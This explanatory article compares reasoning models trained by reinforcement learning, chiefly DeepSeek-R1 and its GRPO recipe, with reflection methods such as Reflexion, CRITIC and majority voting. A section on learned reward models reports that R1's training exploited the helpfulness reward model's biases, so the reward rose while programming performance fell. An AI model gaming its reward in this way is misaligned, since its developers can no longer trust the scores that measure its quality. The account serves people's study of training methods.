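# Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning compared with reflection that uses no outside feedback

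## What reflection, feedback and supervision mean here

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long line of working before it gives an answer. Most such models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and a training program adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a widely studied example. Another way to get better answers is to ask a model to look over its own work without changing the model itself, for instance by having it find the mistake in a solution and write a new one. Reflection is text in which a model examines or revises its own earlier output. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much reflection helps when nothing outside the model indicates whether the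 first answer was right.

The two approaches overlap. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, also writes reflections, and several methods that seem to use only reflection depend on test results or answer keys. Telling the approaches apart requires a few basic concepts.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text $x$, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of these single steps:

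$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$x$ is the context, meaning everything the model reads, including the question, the instructions and any earlier attempts. $\theta$ stands for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Drawing an output from this distribution is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. Because each token is chosen partly by chance, the same model can get a question right on one draw and wrong on the next.

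The formula allows two ways to make right answers more probable. Training changes $\theta$, which affects every later question, while prompting changes $x$, which has an effect only as long as the added text stays in the context. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, also works by changing $x$. Each sentence becomes context for the next, so a line such as "wait, that step is wrong" shifts the probabilities of everything after it.

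In reinforcement learning, a rollout is one complete output sampled during training, and its reward, $r(x,y)$, is its numerical score. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. When the reward comes from a verifier, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

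Two measures of success recur throughout the literature. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased way to estimate the second: sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 50 correct answers in 200, for which pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. (The formula gives 0.948. The lower figure matches the shortcut $1 - 0.75^{10}$, which gives underestimates, according to the 2021 paper.) Almost every batch of ten answers from this model includes a correct one, even though most of its answers are wrong, so a method that could pick out the correct one would greatly improve its accuracy.

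### Where the judgement comes from and where the improvement sits

Outside feedback is information about an output that does not come from the model itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, observed that writers used "self-correction" for different things, and that the most important difference was the source of the feedback. They introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for prompting a model to review and revise its answer without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, keep that definition because a gain made with outside feedback does not show that the model can recognise its own mistakes. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use "self-correction" more broadly, for any revision a language model makes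 at the time of use, with or without tools, and then sort the methods by the source of the feedback. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes much the same distinction between signals contained in the model's own computation and feedback from tools, environments or users.

The same feedback can improve a model's current attempt or, through later training, change the model itself. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by time rather than by source, and their example is a coding agent that repairs a bug. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. All of this happens in the context, and the model's weights stay the same. If its developers later collect the successful and failed attempts and train on them, the same error messages help to change the weights.

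Asking both questions of a method gives four combinations, and each has a well-documented example.

- DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained on reasoning problems by comparing final answers with known ones and by running programs against test cases. An algorithm called GRPO turned the results into changes to the weights.
- Reflexion, from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gives a model a signal of success or failure, has it write a comment on what went wrong, and puts the comment into the context of the next attempt. CRITIC, from Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, has a model check an answer with a search engine or a code interpreter and revise it in the light of what comes back.
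- Prompted self-correction, as Huang and colleagues tested it, takes three prompts: answer the question, review the answer, answer again.
- Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trains a model with its own confidence as the reward. The measure of confidence is how far the next-token probabilities lie from an even spread.

| Judgement | Improvement | Example | What judges the answer | What changes |
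|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Weights | DeepSeek-R1 | Known answers, test cases | The model, for all later questions |
| Outside | Context | Reflexion, CRITIC | Task signals, program runs, search results | The text the model reads next |
| Inside | Context | Prompted self-correction | The model's own review | The text the model reads next |
| Inside | Weights | Intuitor | The model's own confidence | The model, for all later questions |

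Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion "verbal reinforcement learning" because it borrows the cycle of trial, score and adjustment, but it does not update the model's weights. The adjustment is a note in a memory that usually holds one to three entries. Reflexion gets its feedback from the same source as DeepSeek-R1 but does none of the training. Tayal and colleagues credit the term to Reflexion but extend it to methods that do retrain the model, which makes it even less informative. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) experimentally separates the effect of retraining from that of keeping reflections in memory. Its procedure carries no reflection over to later attempts, so any benefit has to come through the weights.

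Reflexion's place in the table also depends on the version. Its evaluator can be an exact-match comparison with the right answer, a hand-written rule or another copy of a language model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists it twice, as intrinsic correction when it runs without tools and as external correction when it runs with them. A Reflexion result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which evaluator was used.

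### Cases that strain the definitions

Much of the disagreement over classification comes from the word "supervision". People can supply a model with questions, right answers, worked reasoning to imitate, or a procedure that checks answers, and writers whose method omits one of these tend to call it unsupervised. DeepSeek-AI stresses that its approach needs no human-labelled reasoning, though it does need the right answers. Zhao and colleagues call Intuitor "fully unsupervised"; it uses no answers, but it trains on 7,500 ready-made problems from the MATH dataset. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "unsupervised" to mean that the reward takes no human effort, so rewards from a compiler or a proof checker qualify. A narrower test is better for comparing methods. It asks whether the model, or the program that trains it, receives information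 from outside the model about whether this output is right. Any such information is the added supervision.

DeepSeek-R1 has no verifier once training is over. When it writes "wait" and goes back over a step, it gets no outside feedback on whether the second thought is better than the first. Its reflection still depends on outside feedback from training, when a very large number of comparisons with known answers shaped its weights.

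Writers disagree about what counts as intrinsic correction because some consider feedback during training and others consider only feedback during use. Kamoi and colleagues list fine-tuning as a source of feedback, separate from intrinsic prompting. Stav and colleagues apply the term intrinsic to any model that revises without tools, labels or human help when it is used, although they note that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons. Tie and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 in a separate class of models with built-in correction. There is some evidence that feedback during training matters later. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on exchanges with a better-informed teacher and trained to predict the teacher's comments. The model became much better at improving its own answers later, when it had only its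 own past attempts to work from. The paper's hypothesis is that the outside signal had built an internal evaluator. DeepSeek-R1 therefore needs separate entries for training, where it had outside supervision, and for use, where it has none, because an experiment on supervision at one stage does not settle questions about the other.

**A model that writes and runs its own tests.** On programming tasks, Reflexion has the model write up to six unit tests, each pairing an input with an expected output, and then runs the model's program against them. Shinn and colleagues call this self-evaluation, while Kamoi and colleagues classify it under external tools. Both are partly right, because running the program provides outside information, but the model itself writes the expected outputs, which can be wrong. The added supervision is the result of the run, so it is only as reliable as the tests. On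 MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed all the model's own tests were incorrect; on the similar HumanEval collection, the figure was 1.4%.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that avoids part of this difficulty. The model invents a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to find the output. When the task is then to predict that output, the right answer comes from the interpreter rather than from the model's guess. The paper accurately describes the method as needing no human supervision, since people supply neither questions nor answers. But the interpreter checks every answer, so the method belongs beside DeepSeek-R1 in the top row of the table.

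**Self-consistency** means sampling several answers to one question from the same model and returning the most frequent. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) calls it "entirely unsupervised" because it needs no annotation, further training or second model. It also involves no reflection, since the model never re-examines an answer. For that reason, Huang and colleagues and Kamoi and colleagues both treat it as a competing method rather than a form of self-correction. It doesn't require changing the model's weights or context, and a short script can count the answers.

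The vote can also serve as a training reward. In Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, the reward has the same form as one from an answer key:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ equals } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With an answer key, $a$ is the known answer. In TTRL, $a$ is the most common answer among the model's own samples. The rest of the training can stay the same, which is why such work often appears under verifiable rewards. He and colleagues nonetheless class the vote as an intrinsic reward, one computed from the model's own outputs, and the information test gives the same result. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*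 (2026) acknowledges that some errors in such labels cannot in general be found or corrected without outside supervision.

**A second language model as judge.** The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) counts feedback from other trained models as external, as do Huang and colleagues. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) puts all feedback from models into one category, whether a model is judging itself or another model. The distinction matters because a judge with different weights and training data may hold knowledge that the first model lacks, in which case its verdict adds supervision. A second copy of the same model with a new prompt adds computation but no new source of information.

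He and colleagues, by contrast, count self-verification as an external reward because many tasks are easier to check than to solve, so a check can be more reliable than the answer. This is a good argument about reliability for some tasks, but the verdict still comes from the model itself. Tayal and colleagues point out that when models in a debate share biases, they tend towards redundant agreement. A judge outside the model can therefore still miss the same errors.

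**An answer key used only to decide when to stop.** Some experiments let a model revise its answer over several rounds and stop as soon as the answer matches the known correct one, called an oracle label. The model never reads the label, so Shinn and colleagues could write that their agent corrects its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer" on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, even though their experiment checked the agent's answer against the label after each trial to decide whether it had succeeded. Huang and colleagues object that much of the improvement comes from using the key.

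Algebra supports the objection. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the chance that a review spoils a right answer, and $w$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one. After one round of review without the oracle label, accuracy is $a(1-c) + (1-a)w$. With the label it is $a + (1-a)w$, because the model reviews only wrong answers. The difference, $ac$, comes entirely from the label, and accuracy with the label cannot fall below $a$ however poor the model's judgement is.

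The remaining gain isn't always a sign of insight either. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. With the answer key, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds; without the key, it fell to 41.8% after two rounds. Guessing randomly among the untried options would raise accuracy from the same 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

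Gou and colleagues report their oracle results separately from the main ones, and Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unrealistic, since anyone who already has the answer doesn't need to ask the model. DeepSeek-R1 also depends on known answers, but this objection doesn't apply to it because its training uses them on one set of questions and the finished model answers new questions without access to the answers.

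## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained against a verifier

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, then used its outputs and other data to build R1, the model intended for general use. R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because its training relied only on automatic scoring of its answers.

### From base model to scored answers

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The company had trained it to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly web pages and e-books. Developers usually follow this stage with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples would narrow what the model tried, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Written solutions often leave out the points where a person checks or revises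 a step.

According to the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the base model's training text included a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in it also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The team believes this earlier exposure to reasoning enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

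During training, each question went into a short template written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant is instructed to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own pair of tags. The template contains no advice on how to reason and no mention of checking.

A program then scored the output by adding two rewards with equal weight:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

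For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer from a specified place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against test cases. The format reward depends on whether the model used the tags. Nothing scores the reasoning, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess earn the same reward if they end in the same answer.

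### The GRPO update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares the scores of several rollouts for the same question. The model produces a group of 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1. The training program collects 8,192 rollouts at a time, from 512 questions, splits them at random into 16 batches and updates the weights once per batch. Each update therefore uses 512 rollouts, as many as the model produces for 32 questions.

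The update increases this quantity:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

where

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - 1$$

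- $x$ is the question in its template, $y_1,\dots,y_G$ are the rollouts for it, and $r_1,\dots,r_G$ are their rewards. $G$ is the size of the group, here 16.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy that produced the rollouts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy from earlier in training.
- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of a rollout's probability now to its probability when the model produced it.
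- $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the average of its group, in standard deviations.
- The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit.
- $D_i$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current model has moved from the reference copy. $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.
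- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and their rollouts.

At the first of the 16 updates, the current model is identical to the copy that produced the rollouts, so every ratio is 1. Apart from the KL penalty, increasing $\mathcal{J}$ then means raising each rollout's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. This log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the rollout's tokens, which all share one advantage. If the final answer is right, a false start, the word "wait" and the corrected step all become more probable. Training can therefore strengthen re-checking without a specific reward for it, provided that rollouts with re-checking reach the right answer more often than other rollouts for the same question.

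By the later updates the weights have changed, so clipping limits how far old rollouts can move the model. The team set $\varepsilon$ to 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which is very permissive. Clipping affects a rollout with a positive advantage only once it has become 11 times as probable as before, compared with 1.2 times for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The lower limit of $1 - 10 = -9$ has no effect, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. The team found that low values of $\varepsilon$ cut off the learning signal from many tokens, while high values can make training unstable.

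The KL penalty was also small, with $\beta$ at 0.001. If the current model gives a rollout half the probability that the reference copy gives it, $D_i$ is $2 - \log 2 - 1 \approx 0.31$, and the penalty is about 0.0003. The program replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without keeping it close to the base model.

Junxiao Song, a DeepSeek researcher, proposed GRPO as a simpler alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO also trains a value model, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished output. This is especially hard for long reasoning, because the language model may later correct an early mistake. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline. In the team's tests on the MATH dataset with a 16-billion-weight model, PPO did considerably worse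 than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning. GRPO's advantages are therefore mostly lower memory use and convenience.

### One group worked by hand

Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts for a question are right and that all 16 use the tags correctly. The format reward is then the same for every rollout and cancels out when the program subtracts the mean. With an accuracy reward of 1 or 0, the rest of the calculation is short:

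$$\text{mean} = \frac{4}{16} = 0.25, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$$

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training makes the four right rollouts more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. Apart from rounding error, the four advantages of $1.73$ and the twelve of $-0.58$ add up to zero.

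If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts in a group are right, each right rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When one rollout out of 16 is right, it receives +3.87 and each of the 15 failures receives −0.26. When 15 are right, each success receives +0.26 and the one failure receives −3.87. GRPO therefore weights rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones most heavily.

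When all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. The standard deviation is also zero, so the program must avoid dividing by it. The KL penalty still applies to such groups. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) found in its experiments that leaving these groups out made training more stable and improved the results.

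The base model must therefore already succeed sometimes. If its chance of solving a question is 1%, all 16 rollouts fail with probability $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, and most of the computing time spent on that question is wasted. At 15.6%, the base model's average on a competition discussed below, that probability is about 7%. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as especially severe when a model has had no exposure to a domain or a style of reasoning. The model can still learn to use the tags from 16 wrong answers if some contain them and others don't, but it learns nothing about how to solve the question.

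### What changed during R1-Zero's training

The team's main measure was AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several samples, it reached 86.7% using 16 samples. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not have this kind of training, gained fewer points from voting, going from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 samples per question.

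R1-Zero improved most on harder problems. On the MATH dataset, it soon reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and stayed there. Its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%.

The AIME 2024 figure warrants some caution for two reasons. The team used this test as its primary validation set, so it could see the score while making design decisions. Paraphrased test questions may also have reached the training data. The team removed about six million mathematical texts that shared ten-word sequences or similar overlaps with test material, but acknowledges that such a filter misses rewordings. AIME 2025 is a better check because it appeared after training ended. The finished R1 solved 75% of it, compared with 79.8% of AIME 2024, so most of the improvement carried over to new problems.

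R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. Part of the growth came after the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about update 8,200, when accuracy and length both jumped.

R1-Zero also began to use more words that suggest reflection. Three experts listed ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and their combined count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after update 8,000. In one example, R1-Zero is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the beginning.

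The team called this an "aha moment" and first described it in rather human terms. It later toned down such language in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The word counts are weak evidence that self-correction improved. Longer outputs contain more words of every kind, the list includes common words such as "but" and "however", and the surge in "wait" came at about the time the team raised the length limit. The counts also don't show whether re-checking fixed any errors. They do show that R1-Zero used more reflective language when it was rewarded only for its final answers and formatting. Researchers dispute whether training created this behaviour or brought out something the base model could already do.

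### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. The model also did poorly at general writing and following instructions. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, starting from the base model rather than R1-Zero's weights.

R1's training began with fine-tuning on a few thousand "cold-start" examples. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using these as examples, and people checked the results. The team preferred examples that included reflection and verification. R1's way of checking its work is therefore partly an imitation of text that people selected and edited, unlike R1-Zero's. The team cautions that R1's vivid first-person style reflects their engineering and should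 not be taken for human-like intelligence.

Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards came next. It also included a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable but made coding slightly worse.

The team then sampled many solutions from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. For some questions, DeepSeek-V3 judged correctness by comparing the answer with a reference answer. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from DeepSeek-V3's own fine-tuning data. The team started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on both sets. The new model scored 78.1% on AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning of its own. A model can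 evidently acquire much of the skill by imitating good reasoning that a verifier helped to produce.

The last stage was 1,700 more updates of reinforcement learning, with general requests added in the final 400. Those requests have no answer key, so the team scored the responses with reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict a rating. The team trained one to rate helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and another to rate safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

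| Model | Latest training step | What judged or shaped the outputs | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | Known answers, test cases, format rule | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model | Thousands of solutions, with human rewriting and checks | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards, language consistency | 74.0% | 55.8% |
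| R1 Dev3 | Fresh fine-tuning of the base model | About 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards, and learned reward models in the last 400 updates | 79.8% | 87.6% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 gives models general instructions and measures how often a language-model judge prefers their responses. The large gain in the last row comes from a stage that similarly rewarded responses another language model preferred. The team collected those preferences with the prompt format of ArenaHard, a related benchmark on which R1 also improved sharply. Human votes are better evidence that users liked the result, and in late January 2025 R1 shared first place on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena under a ranking that corrects for style.

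R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some benchmarks, despite its extra training stages. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero scored 75.8%.

### Hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute

The DeepSeek-R1 team argues in its conclusion that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. The team's data and experiments support the importance of each to different degrees.

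The questions for reinforcement learning came from five areas:

| Area | Number | Content | What judged the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international olympiads | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Competition-style programming problems; the team also describes 8,000 bug fixes from real GitHub issues | Test cases |
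| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry | Match with the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web and computer-generated problems | Automatic check |
| General | 66,000 | Writing, editing, factual questions and role-play, with a further 12,000 on harmlessness | Learned reward models |

The figures in the table may not cover all the questions R1-Zero was trained on. Its 10,400 updates used 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats. The team reports this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the four reasoning areas in the table total only 80,000.

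GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others for the same question, so the model gets no useful reward signal from a question it solves in all 16 rollouts. This is the argument for training on hard questions, although a question the model never solves is just as useless. The early plateau on easy MATH problems fits this argument, but the evidence is indirect because the team does not compare training on hard questions with training on easy ones. Good questions are those the current model solves some of the time, so the right set changes as the model improves.

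Because training needed a reliable verifier, the team left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness was hard to determine automatically. For programming contests whose test cases were not public, it had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs to generate tests. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed known incorrect ones. This filtering relied on thousands of problems for which people had already submitted both correct and incorrect programs, so much of the tests' reliability came from human work.

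Even an accurate answer key can give a misleading signal about reasoning. The science questions have four to eight options. A model that guesses at random among four will be right in about 4 of 16 rollouts, as in the group worked out above, and each lucky guess then receives an advantage of +1.73. This luck tends to average out over many questions, because no way of guessing is consistently right, but it adds noise to training.

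Compute mattered but was not sufficient. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, and its scores were still rising late in training. The team had earlier tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their outputs grew longer and repetitive. A 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 updates. The same base model reached 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples instead.

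These results add a fourth requirement, a capable base model, which the team acknowledges in its supplement. Size is only a rough guide to capability. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO also improved a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from R1's outputs, from 29% to at most 32% on AIME 2024 and from 83% to 87% on a set of 500 MATH problems. These models could already solve some of the problems, as GRPO requires.

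### Learned reward models and reward hacking

The team decided against training a neural network to grade reasoning, although one would have removed the need for an answer key on every question. It had observed that such networks are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed. Retraining the network to fix each flaw would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

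The team also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. The models proved useful for ranking finished answers, but in large-scale training their benefits did not justify the added computation.

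The clearest case of reward hacking in *DeepSeek-R1* involved the helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The team attributed this to the model learning to produce responses that suited the reward model's biases, and therefore used the learned reward models only in the last 400 updates.

That graph is good evidence that a rising reward can accompany worse reasoning. It is less conclusive about the cause, because training on general requests might weaken a model's programming even if the helpfulness scores were perfectly accurate. A direct test of hacking would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same responses. The graph also does not show what would happen if a neural network graded mathematics, an option the team had rejected.

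The team found that a language model could check short answers reliably when it was given the reference answer. This worked less well for essays and other open-ended work, where no single reference answer exists.

### How the practice has changed since R1

In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train large reasoning models after their initial training. GRPO was still widely used, with changes to the parts that had made it unstable.

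*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two of them. The rollouts come from an older copy of the model, so the KL formula in R1's recipe gives a biased estimate for the current one. DeepSeek corrected this by weighting each term by the ratio of the two copies' probabilities. It also began leaving out rollouts with negative advantages when the current model had moved too far from the copy that produced them. R1's clipping, with $\varepsilon$ at 10, had not limited how far an update could lower the probability of such rollouts. Others have dropped the KL penalty. The training recipe in *DeepTool* (2026), a method for models that use tools while they reason, sets $\beta$ to zero and averages the GRPO loss over all the tokens in a group.

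Verifiers are now also used for longer tasks. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took too long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system the company built for its V4 models that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once. A model can execute commands and edit files in these environments during training.

DeepSeek also structured V4's training differently. It used GRPO to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then combined more than ten of them into one through on-policy distillation. In this step, the combined model writes its own outputs, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Distillation replaced the stage in which R1 learned from several kinds of reward at once. The model receives guidance on every token instead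 of one score for a whole output, but the guidance comes from specialists whose skills still depend on earlier rewards.

The larger change is for tasks that are hard to verify, where DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that return only a number. V4 judges its own outputs by reasoning about them with written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and reports that the method needs only a small set of human annotations. But part of the judgement now happens inside the model, and the rubrics and annotations are the only outside information left. The R1 team had warned that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues, and in V4 the same weights produce both the answers and the judgements.

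## Outside feedback without training: Reflexion and CRITIC

Reflexion and CRITIC showed in 2023 that a test result or a known answer can also help a model whose weights never change. Reflexion restarts a whole task after a failure, while CRITIC checks and edits a single answer. Both papers include ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time, which help separate the effect of the outside information from that of the reflection.

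### Reflexion's loop, followed through one task

Reflexion has three components, each of which can be a language model. The actor attempts the task, either by writing a chain of thought or by following ReAct, a format in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. The evaluator scores the attempt. The self-reflection model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time. The task then starts again from the beginning, with the lessons in the actor's context:

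$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m_t), \qquad r_t = E(y_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \text{the latest } \Omega \text{ of } (m_t, s_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is attempt $t$, $E$ is the evaluator, $s_t$ is the new lesson and $m_t$ is the memory. Shinn and colleagues set the limit $\Omega$ to three lessons for household tasks and question answering, and to one for programming. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

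One Reflexion example comes from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. The agent is told to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a room with furniture that includes two desks and six drawers. In the first trial, it searches the drawers and then finds a mug on desk 1, where the simulator also lists a desk lamp. It picks up the mug but overlooks the lamp. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one and tries to use it. The simulator returns "Nothing happens", the agent repeats the action, and the trial fails.

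The reflection advises the agent to look for the lamp before the mug, and to go to desk 1, where the lamp is. In the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. The advice about order makes no difference, since the agent again takes the mug first. The lamp's location helps, because the room is the same in both trials. The simulator had already provided this location in the first trial, but it was one fact in a long record, and the reflection puts it where the agent will use it.

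### What judged each attempt

The evaluator differed between experiments, and so did the amount of outside information it supplied.

| Task | Evaluator | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Hand-written rule, or a language model | about 75% | 97% |
| HotPotQA, searching Wikipedia (GPT-4) | Exact match with the right answer | 39% | 51% |
| HotPotQA, relevant articles supplied (GPT-4) | Exact match with the right answer | 68% | 80% |
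| HumanEval, Python | Self-written tests, then executed | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Self-written tests, then executed | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems, Python | Self-written tests, then executed | 7.5% | 15.0% |

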